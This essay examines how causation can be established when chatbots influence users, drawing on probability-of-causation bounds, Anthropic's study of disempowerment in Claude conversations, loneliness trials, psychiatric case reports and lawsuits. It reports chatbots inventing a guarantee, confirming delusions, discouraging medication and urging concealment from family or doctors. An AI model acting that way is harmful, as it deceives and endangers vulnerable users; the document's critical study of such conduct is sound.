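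The opposite problem arises when several causes are each necessary. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes an effect as the result of component causes that are sufficient together. The saver might have switched only because the chatbot gave her a guarantee in the same week that her employer paid her a bonus. If either had been missing, she would have stayed. Each is then fully a cause, and the shares of blame add up to 200%. Similarly, in studies of lung cancer among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, the fractions attributable to each can sum to more than one. Dawid and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, and recommend saying "a cause" instead of "the cause". The company therefore can't clear its chatbot just by showing that something else also mattered.

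The saver who talked to the chatbot about money every week for two years would probably still have bought the shares if any one of those hundred or so conversations had not happened. If none of them had happened, she might never have thought of it. Each conversation therefore seems harmless when considered alone, even though together they changed her decision. Dawid and Musio raise a similar difficulty about a patient who took a drug for three years and developed diabetes. We can ask whether she developed it because she took the drug at all, or because she took it for three years rather than two, and each question compares her with a different imaginary patient. Tian and Pearl concede that their measures are too crude for causes that work in stages.

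Long exposure also spoils the evidence that narrows the range. A note that the saver wrote after a year of weekly chats doesn't show what she was like before the chatbot began to influence her. Anyone who used it to choose a comparison group would match her with people who were already as bold as the chatbot had made her, and would miss much of the chatbot's effect.

Unlike a drug, a chatbot's replies also depend on what the user types. Suppose she asked four times whether she could lose money, and only the fourth reply contained the guarantee. Her own questions would have helped produce the statement that then influenced her. The trial can still estimate the effect of having access to the chatbot, since random assignment covers whatever conversations people go on to have. The effect of the guarantee itself is harder to estimate. People who keep pressing for reassurance are more likely to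 get a guarantee, and they may also be more eager to buy, in which case comparing savers who received one with savers who didn't would exaggerate its effect. Researchers would have to randomise the guarantee itself, and even then the two sets of conversations would differ in other ways after the first altered reply, because the users would be responding to different things.

Tian and Pearl's method also assumes that a person's susceptibility stays constant over the period in question. They consider this reasonable for a patient's response to a drug, but less so in an economy, where people constantly react to outside events and to each other. A person in a conversation about money likewise reacts to outside events and to the other participant.

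### Compared with what

The trial compared the chatbot with no advice, but few people with a question about their savings would do nothing if the chatbot were unavailable. Suppose the researchers had tested several alternatives and that, as before, 35% of the people given the chatbot switched.

| What the saver would have had instead | Share who switch with it | Lowest probability that the chatbot made the difference |
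| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 20% | 43% |
| A web search | 24% | 31% |
| A neutral AI | 28% | 20% |
| A human adviser | 33% | 6% |
| A rival's sales chatbot | 40% | 0% |

The upper limit is 100% in every row. Assuming that nobody is put off would remove the uncertainty, but that assumption is much harder to defend in the lower rows. It is debatable when the chatbot is compared with no advice, and hardly credible when it is compared with a human adviser, because it would then mean that everyone who would have switched after seeing the adviser also switches after using the chatbot. Some people trust a human adviser more, and others trust a chatbot more. The chatbot and the adviser could therefore produce nearly the same total while persuading largely different savers, so a figure as low as 6% is no evidence that the chatbot changed few people's decisions.

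*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a single formula for such comparisons, which gives the tightest possible limits on the probability of causation for any number of discrete alternatives and outcomes. But no formula can determine which alternative is the right one. Dawid and colleagues call this alternative the "counterfactual foil", and observe that a woman who took two aspirins might otherwise have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head.

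Even after someone picks a foil, they still have to decide what else to hold fixed in the imagined world. Dawid and Musio discuss American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra healthcare costs caused by the companies' concealment of the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine people living exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid and Musio say that such choices are a matter of imagination rather than science, and should suit the problem.

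The brother's complaint determines the sensible foil. If he objects that the chatbot lied, he should compare it with the same chatbot without the lie. If he thinks his sister should never have taken financial advice from a machine, he should compare it with what she would have done that evening instead, and he may find that she would have looked up the fund online and bought it anyway. He can't fairly complain about the lie and then use the figure for no advice, because that figure also counts everyone whom the chatbot's honest arguments persuaded.

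### When the cause is certain

Now suppose that nobody in the no-advice group switches and 15% of the chatbot group do. The lower limit rises to 100%, so everyone in the chatbot group who switched did so because of the chat. If the trial's percentages apply to the saver, this includes her, and the brother has established his second claim as firmly as anyone could.

He still hasn't established the third, because an honest chatbot and a lying one could both produce these numbers. A further trial with the false guarantee filtered out could show that the lie was necessary, which would be damning. But if the trial instead filtered out the true and alarming line about inflation, it could only show that the line works, not whether it works by informing her or by bypassing her judgement.

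The fourth claim doesn't follow from the second either. Another saver might have switched on the same evening for the same reason, then sold three months later at a large profit. Chatting with the AI would then have caused both decisions but financially harmed only one of the two people.

A chatbot can also undermine a person's autonomy even when it didn't cause their loss. A saver might have already chosen the share fund for her own reasons, then replaced those reasons with the chatbot's false guarantee. She would have lost the same money without the chatbot, but because of it she invested believing that she couldn't lose.

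## Evidence from real conversations with AI systems

Most experiments on AI persuasion put people into conversations that researchers designed, often about funds or campaign groups that don't exist. AI companies hold records of many millions of conversations that people started for their own reasons, with their own marriages, health and savings at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million of these records for signs that an AI could distort what users believed, valued or did. All the conversations were with Claude, the chatbot from Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers.

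### Rating what could happen

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates the person's position, which they submit because they are short of time.

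A false belief alone meets this definition, so the definition covers the false guarantee, which Frankfurt's theory misses. Losing a skill is not enough to meet it, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still act on what matters to her.

A transcript rarely shows what the user values or what she did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, a rating of how far a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, where the potential is high even when the doctor is excellent, because the doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness.

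For value judgments and actions, potential mostly means how much the person delegates to the AI. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message telling an abusive former partner to stay away, and she sends it word for word. Having Claude choose the words would count towards a higher rating, even though she may be doing exactly what she values.

The table shows what each rating means and roughly how often it occurred, using figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of the research.

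| Rating | Beliefs about reality | Value judgments | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | The AI lets a small factual error pass (1 in 60) | The user occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right (1 in 70) | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) |
| Moderate | The AI supports questionable beliefs (1 in 245) | The user regularly has the AI judge right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) |
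| Severe | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts (1 in 1,300, or 0.076%) | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI (1 in 2,100) | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

These averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe ratings were very rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received such ratings. A company whose users mostly discuss relationships could therefore find a much higher overall rate, even if its chatbot behaved no worse.

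The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If every user had 200 conversations a year and severe reality distortion potential occurred at random, about 14% of users would have at least one such conversation. If the same few people kept having them, the share would be far smaller. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

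### One labeller and fifty conversations

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week, 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers used AI models to analyze them because there were too many for a person to read, and privacy rules would have forbidden it anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as routine coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these against written instructions. The researchers saw totals and machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

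To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of potential, and four covered circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus gave exactly the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Only one person did the labelling, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. When Sturgeon and colleagues had several people rate how much AI replies supported human agency, agreement was low. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as precise estimates.

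### Regret as a marker

Users sometimes say enough for a reader to judge that the potential for disempowerment became real. Sharma and colleagues call this actualised disempowerment, and used Opus to look for it in conversations that the model had rated moderate or severe.

For actions, the user had to have done something because of the AI and to express regret, resentment or a sense that the action wasn't really theirs. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". For value judgments, the user had to adopt a value from the AI and later disown it. For beliefs, the user didn't have to express regret, only to say that a false belief had taken hold or deepened, or that they had acted on it. When the evidence was unclear, Opus was supposed to answer "unknown".

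It found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). It found no actualised value judgment distortion.

The saver would probably not appear in these figures. If Claude had invented the guarantee, the conversation might well rate as severe, since the instructions treat financial decisions above $10,000 as high-stakes. But she didn't move her money until the next day. Her last message might have been "That makes sense, I'll do it tomorrow", and the instructions tell Opus not to infer anything from a plan or polite agreement. She would be counted only if she said outright that she was now convinced, or came back to the same conversation to report what she had done.

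The saver who talked to a chatbot every week for two years would be excluded for a different reason. She is proud of her new boldness, and under the instructions, a user who feels that a new view represents her values counts as having learned something. So the finding of no value judgment distortion gives almost no information about the cases philosophers find hardest, in which the influence that changes a person also makes her approve of the change. The claim in the title of *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding, but both could be right, because people who are content with a change in their values have nothing to regret.

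Regret can also pick out the wrong cases. One example of action distortion is a user whose family is upset because the user said what the AI had suggested, but honest and well-chosen words can upset a family too. Another is a user who keeps returning to the chatbot despite knowing they shouldn't, which is a real complaint but quite different from having acted on bad advice.

### Whether the figures are lower bounds

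Sharma and colleagues have good reason to say that their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably lower bounds. A user may never notice that her beliefs or actions have been distorted, or may notice and tell a friend instead of the chatbot. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter also discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

But a count is a lower bound only if the missed cases outnumber the wrongly flagged ones, and even a small error rate matters when real cases are rare. About 13,200 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, and Opus flagged 270 of these, about 2%, as actualised. If it wrongly flagged 2% of such conversations, all 270 could be false positives. For beliefs, it flagged 720 of some 7,200 conversations, about 10%, so the error rate would have to be much higher for all of those to be false positives.

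The researchers have little direct evidence about errors. They adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them on a handful of genuine examples, and they argue that a program prone to false alarms would have produced many during the search for those examples. The result for value judgments gives this argument some unintended support, because Opus checked about 7,900 conversations for actualised value distortion and flagged none. Instructions that demand explicit regret therefore don't seem to set off many false alarms, and the instructions for actions make nearly the same demand.

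The count for beliefs is less reliable, because Opus had to judge whether a belief was false from the user's account alone. For example, a woman who thanks Claude for confirming her belief that her husband is tracking her phone may be deluded or correct.

So more than 0.018% of conversations plausibly lead to something the user regrets, but that is not a lower bound on the harm AI causes. People who regret a message may blame the chatbot for what they would have written anyway, much as the students blamed the power saw. The figure for beliefs also includes people who arrived with a delusion and left with a stronger one, and there is no evidence of how strong it would have become without the chatbot.

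### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users had rated about 80% of these conversations favourably.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality, value judgment or action distortion received more thumbs up than average. Conversations with actualised reality distortion also had above-average ratings, but those with actualised value judgment or action distortion received far fewer thumbs up. Opus evidently flagged some actualised value judgment distortion here, though it had found none in the December sample.

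Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see these conversations at the time and afterwards. However, the low ratings partly result from the method, because Opus flagged distorted actions and values largely based on signs of regret, and people who regret what a chatbot led them to do will naturally rate it badly. The result for beliefs is more telling because regret wasn't required. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still liked the conversation, which fits the finding of Cheng and colleagues that people call a flattering chatbot "objective". A company that used thumbs-up ratings to look for manipulated users would overlook these users.

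Companies often train a chatbot using scores from a second model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented conversations and found that choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

One of their examples shows how small the difference between the two kinds of reply can be. A tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat first and then go back to the report. The one classified as disempowering gives orders, while the other adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored the orders higher, and a hungry person with a deadline would probably not be wrong to prefer them too.

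### Which came first

Even with perfect ratings, we wouldn't know what the AI changed. Imagine a man who believes his colleagues are spying on him. He describes a printer fault to Claude, which replies "CONFIRMED", and he writes that he always knew. The reply is clearly bad, but he already held the belief and might have found the same encouragement in an online forum.

Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion potential came mostly from the AI agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom from invention. Users looked for agreement, got it, and built on it. In most groups of such conversations, their claims grew as the conversation went on. This is only weak evidence that the replies mattered, because a delusion can also grow without help, and someone who is becoming ill may type more as their delusion grows. To separate the effect of the replies from the course of the illness,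 researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who got replies that challenged them.

Selection is a related problem. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts or complete isolation, and distortion was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. Vulnerable people may be easier to mislead, but a crisis can also lead someone to turn to a chatbot, ask it to take over their decisions, and later regret what they did. The crisis would then explain both the vulnerability and the regret. Some of the association may also come from the method, since the same model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same text. A sentence like "I can't think for myself" would raise several ratings at once.

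Anthropic concludes more firmly in its summary that users are not being passively manipulated, and that disempowerment comes from people voluntarily giving up their autonomy while Claude obliges. The transcripts show users asking "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", but they don't show whether those users had learned to ask from months of confident answers, or whether they had anybody else to turn to. People also ask their solicitors what to do, and we hold solicitors responsible for the answers. Anthropic also says that reducing Claude's sycophancy is necessary, so it doesn't attribute the problem entirely to users.

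The trend over time needs the same caution. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the new models alone probably don't explain the rise, because it took months and their effect should have appeared at once.

The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about broken code and 20 conversations with severe potential, a rate of 2%. A better model then cuts the complaints to 100. The same 20 conversations are now among 800, so the rate rises to 2.5% even though Claude behaves no differently in them. Rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't explain the whole increase. But users may have become more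 willing to confide in a chatbot, or to rate the conversations in which they did. Sharma and colleagues say their data don't support a causal claim about any particular model.

### Studies that come closer to cause

Running a trial alongside usage records can make them more informative. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a 28-day randomised trial. In both, heavy users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people.

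The agreement between the two methods does not prove that heavy use makes people dependent. The researchers varied which version of ChatGPT participants had and what they told them to do with it. Participants who used it for longer ended up worse off, but unless the researchers also assigned usage time, this comparison is as open to selection effects as one based on usage logs. People who were lonelier at the start also did worse, and loneliness is an obvious reason to spend more time with a chatbot.

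In the trial, participants who talked to ChatGPT aloud had better emotional well-being when the researchers adjusted for how long they used it. But if a pleasant voice makes people talk for longer, this adjustment removes part of the voice's effect.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and were willing to give it up for $40 a week. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 14 days in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other.

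The group that went without AI for longer became about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the other group, and saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the block ended, but emotional state and broader well-being didn't detectably change. Because assignment was random, prior loneliness can't easily explain the difference, although participants knew which group they were in.

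The researchers also asked about autonomy, but found much weaker evidence of an effect. The groups didn't differ when the block ended. Two weeks later, those who had gone without AI for longer reported a greater sense of autonomy, by 0.18 standard deviations, but this was only just statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. By then, 76% of the longer-block group were still responding, compared with 66% of the other group, so the groups no longer quite matched the original random assignment. Like the questionnaires discussed earlier, this one measured only how autonomous people felt.

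The follow-up also showed why it helps to have usage records as well as people's own reports. People in the longer group reported less current AI use than people in the other group reported. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT data, the difference in use between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. People in the longer group may have misjudged their own use or cut back on other AI systems, or the smaller sample may have hidden a real difference.

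*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to do something else. Random assignment puts lonely people in both groups, so the researchers could test whether vulnerable users are more affected without the result depending on who chooses to download the app. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses quasi-experiments on social media data, in which researchers don't assign people to groups. Researchers usually make such comparisons fairer by matching users with non-users who looked similar beforehand. Matching accounts for differences that show up in earlier posts, but not for events people didn't post about, such as a breakup.

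Following people for longer doesn't by itself establish cause and effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves with each session, whichever version they had. Closeness might lead people to confide, confiding might make them feel close, or both might come from habit. The researchers make no causal claim about this relationship and suggest that later studies test whether a change in one predicts a later change in the other.

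### What linked records would add

None of these studies follows one person from her values, through a conversation, to a decision and its result. That would require volunteers who agree to link several records. The saver, for example, would write down her aims beforehand, as suggested earlier, share her conversations for a year or two, and let researchers see whether she moved the money. They would also interview her at intervals to learn of any regrets she never typed into the chat.

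With records like these, researchers could calculate rates per person instead of per conversation, and check whether a person's values came before the chatbot's influence. To learn about cause, they would still have to vary something at random, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the volunteers a version that questions unsupported beliefs more firmly. At the December rate, 10,000 volunteers having 200 conversations a year each would have about 960 conversations a year with actualised reality distortion, though these might come from only a few hundred people.

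The volunteers would not be typical. Only 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues shared even basic usage data, which doesn't include anything they wrote. Someone who thinks intelligence agencies are watching him is unlikely to hand over his chats and bank statements, yet such beliefs are among the most worrying that Sharma and colleagues found. Those who did agree might confide less in a chatbot if they knew a researcher would read the conversation.

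Stronger privacy protection makes the research harder to check. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR study roughly 250,000 conversations each. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only categories and percentages. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and says that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories without anyone noticing, because nobody can read the originals. The teams tried out their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations.

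How much people appear to hand over to AI depends heavily on how the measure is worded. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues found severe action distortion potential in one in 6,000. These findings are compatible because a person can have Claude draft an important legal letter and still decide what it should say, and the Stanford team found that people usually did set the direction.

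Letting researchers read full transcripts would make such errors easier to find, but it would also put users' privacy at greater risk. A leak could expose a user's illness, debts and affair, and removing her name would not help much if the conversations described her job, her town and her children. She can accept that risk for herself, but not for her husband, whose messages she pasted into the chat to ask whether he was lying.

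## Clinical case reports and lawsuits

Researchers who study large collections of conversations can seldom read any of them in full, but patients and bereaved families sometimes share complete records. Since 2025, psychiatrists have published case reports based on some of these records, and lawyers have filed lawsuits based on others.

### What a single case can show

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with ChatGPT. By the time he reached hospital, he believed that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it.

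He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding." It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He turned it down and told the doctors that advice from a chatbot had influenced him.

A trial might show that chatbots make patients more likely to refuse medication, but not how any particular patient came to refuse it. This record contains the exact wording of the exchange, including the man's side. It also shows that ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, and that he made many of the grandest suggestions himself. He never asked for flattery in this transcript, but he may have in another chat that the psychiatrists didn't see.

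A single case provides no comparison. People in a manic episode often refuse medication because they don't think they are ill, so this man might have refused it anyway. He refused olanzapine again some weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to his illness speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause.

### How psychiatrists judged causation

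*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional, had no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself, and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. She was admitted to a psychiatric hospital hours later.

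Ms. A was also taking a prescribed stimulant, had a history of depression, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues list these as alternative or contributing causes. They still conclude from her chat logs that ChatGPT helped form her delusions and was not merely their subject, as a television might be. A psychiatrist outside the team told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

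Doctors who suspect a drug is causing a symptom sometimes stop the drug to see if the symptom fades, then restart it to see if the symptom returns. Something similar happened to Ms. A by accident. She recovered in hospital, went home and resumed using ChatGPT, and three months later the delusions came back. But her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had just lost sleep on a flight. By then she was using a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. That suggests she didn't need encouragement the second time, though she may have needed it when the belief was new.

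Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also had drug-induced psychosis.

Causation is easier to judge when a chatbot's advice leads to an act with known effects. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, the psychiatrists Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe treating a 19-year-old man who already had psychosis and wasn't improving on medication. A chatbot he called "Noah" had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The psychiatrists call this a "likely contributor" to the drug's failure, but acknowledge that he may have skipped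 doses because he didn't believe he was ill. Missed doses are known to make treatment fail, so the only uncertain step is why he missed them.

In another case, from 2025, a man developed psychosis after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors have known for a century that bromide can cause psychosis. His doctors did not have his chat log, so they couldn't check what the chatbot had told him.

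When delusions develop during conversations with a chatbot, even the direction of causation is uncertain. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, quotes Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, on three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis, much as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe.

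Coincidence is also a serious possibility because so many people use chatbots. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 200,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would talk to a chatbot as they became ill, and some would have delusions about it, since delusions tend to involve current technology.

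Studies of many patients provide only limited evidence of harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish psychiatric service (Fortune, 2026) for reports "compatible with" harm. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, 181 notes about 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and two raters judged that 38 of these patients had potentially come to harm, including 11 whose delusions had worsened.

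Chatbots don't necessarily harm 30% of the patients who use them, because doctors are more likely to write about a patient's chatbot use when it worries them. Most patients who use chatbots without trouble probably never appear in a search of clinical notes. The number of worrying notes also rose over time, but doctors were hearing more about the problem during the same period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions, which goes further than the study's design allows.

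*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times. In one year, one forensic psychiatrist evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and judged that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two. This account is more informative than most because it includes the total number of people evaluated, but it is still one clinician's judgement, with no comparison group.

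*Characterizing the spiral*, a review published in June 2026, concludes that no reported case has established that AI interaction caused a delusion. *The Parallel Consultation*, published two months later, treats the reports as a source of hypotheses about how chatbots might reinforce delusions. It is sensible for science to require that causation be established, but a doctor deciding whether to restrict a patient's chatbot use, or a court deciding a lawsuit, can't wait for that.

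### Legal tests of causation

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Suppose the saver sues the company whose chatbot gave her the false guarantee. Lawyers would divide the question of cause into several parts, and her choice to move the money would matter differently in each.

General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in this case. General causation is settled for bromide but not for chatbots and psychosis. The trials of manipulative AI provide reasonable evidence that it can cause bad purchases, so the saver's dispute would mostly be about specific causation. Such trials alone would rarely settle that, even with the rule of thumb that the risk must double. Her choice to buy doesn't count against general causation, because the chatbot is alleged to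 be able to influence such choices.

Under the but-for test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Here, the answer depends on why she chose the share fund. The claim fails if she would have chosen it anyway, but if the guarantee changed her mind, the fact that she tapped "confirm" herself is no defence.

California juries usually decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor but needn't be the only cause. The but-for test still applies in most cases, but courts make an exception when two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. That exception might help the saver whose colleague emailed her the same false claim ten minutes later. Her own choice and the chatbot's reply can both be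 substantial factors, in which case the jury can divide fault by percentage and reduce her damages.

Foreseeability concerns what the company should have expected. A company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee people relying on a guarantee from its own investment chatbot. It could more easily argue that it couldn't foresee an unusual choice, such as someone betting the money on a horse because the chatbot had used a racing metaphor.

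An intervening act is something that happens between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and it can end the defendant's liability if it is independent or unexpected enough. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act because it is the person's own deliberate act. They have made exceptions, as in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), where a California appeals court held that someone who negligently causes a mental condition may be liable if that condition produces an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. Criminal courts have sometimes gone further. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2017), a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging her friend's suicide. He relied on a moment when the friend had stopped his attempt and she told him to go on.

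The dispute over intervening acts raises in court the philosophers' question of how autonomous a choice was. The freer and better informed the choice, the stronger the argument that responsibility passes to the person who made it. A family that blames a chatbot therefore often has to argue that the choice was not fully the person's own, which is easier to argue about a 14-year-old than about a capable adult.

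Lawyers might also allege undue influence. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson says this could be difficult, because the influencer must benefit from the decision, and it is hard to see how a chatbot benefits from a user's suicide. The saver could show a benefit more easily if the company earned a fee on the fund.

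### Three lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. According to *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (Sen, 2026), she claimed that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot had played a part in his death.

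Early in the case, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge was not prepared to accept this argument, and that she allowed product-liability claims because the allegations concerned design features. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so her ruling did not establish what caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

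Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their allegation that ChatGPT made their son psychologically dependent on it and then encouraged him to end his life. They say that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. If accurate, this is unusually direct evidence, because it suggests that he had not made a final decision and that somebody might have intervened.

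The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. This is relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, but not to whether ChatGPT changed what he did. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, which is harder to interpret because a reply urging someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide.

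Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025) reports that the boy's father said he was certain his son "would be here but for ChatGPT". OpenAI confirmed that the chat logs were authentic but said they lacked full context. In its answer to the court that November, it denied causing the boy's death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI had also acknowledged publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which makes it harder to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

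Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) describes their account. After learning that she would lose her job, Wan worried that her medication was affecting her speech and would harm her prospects. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her plan how to come off it, advised her not to tell her doctors, and explained away symptoms that may have been signs of seizures. She reportedly raised concerns about the plan at least 158 times.

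The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used an older model that is no longer available. The company had not yet answered in court.

| Case | The family's causal story | The company's causal story | Status in early November 2026 |
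| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia | An intimate relationship with a chatbot contributed to the boy's death | No court tested one | Agreement to settle announced in January 2026 |
| Raine | ChatGPT created dependence, kept his family away and encouraged him | Earlier illness and misuse of the product; ChatGPT repeatedly pointed him to help | No verdict reported |
| Wan | ChatGPT planned the withdrawal, hid it from doctors and dismissed warning signs | Not yet set out in court | Newly filed |

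The evidence differs for the two causal links in the Wan case. One link is from stopping the medication to the death. About 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly each year, so an average patient's risk over the 25 days of the alleged plan would be about 1 in 15,000. Wan's epilepsy was reportedly severe, so her own risk may have been higher. But stopping anti-seizure medication is a recognised danger. If stopping multiplied her risk by ten (an invented figure), the probability that it caused her death would be at least 90%.

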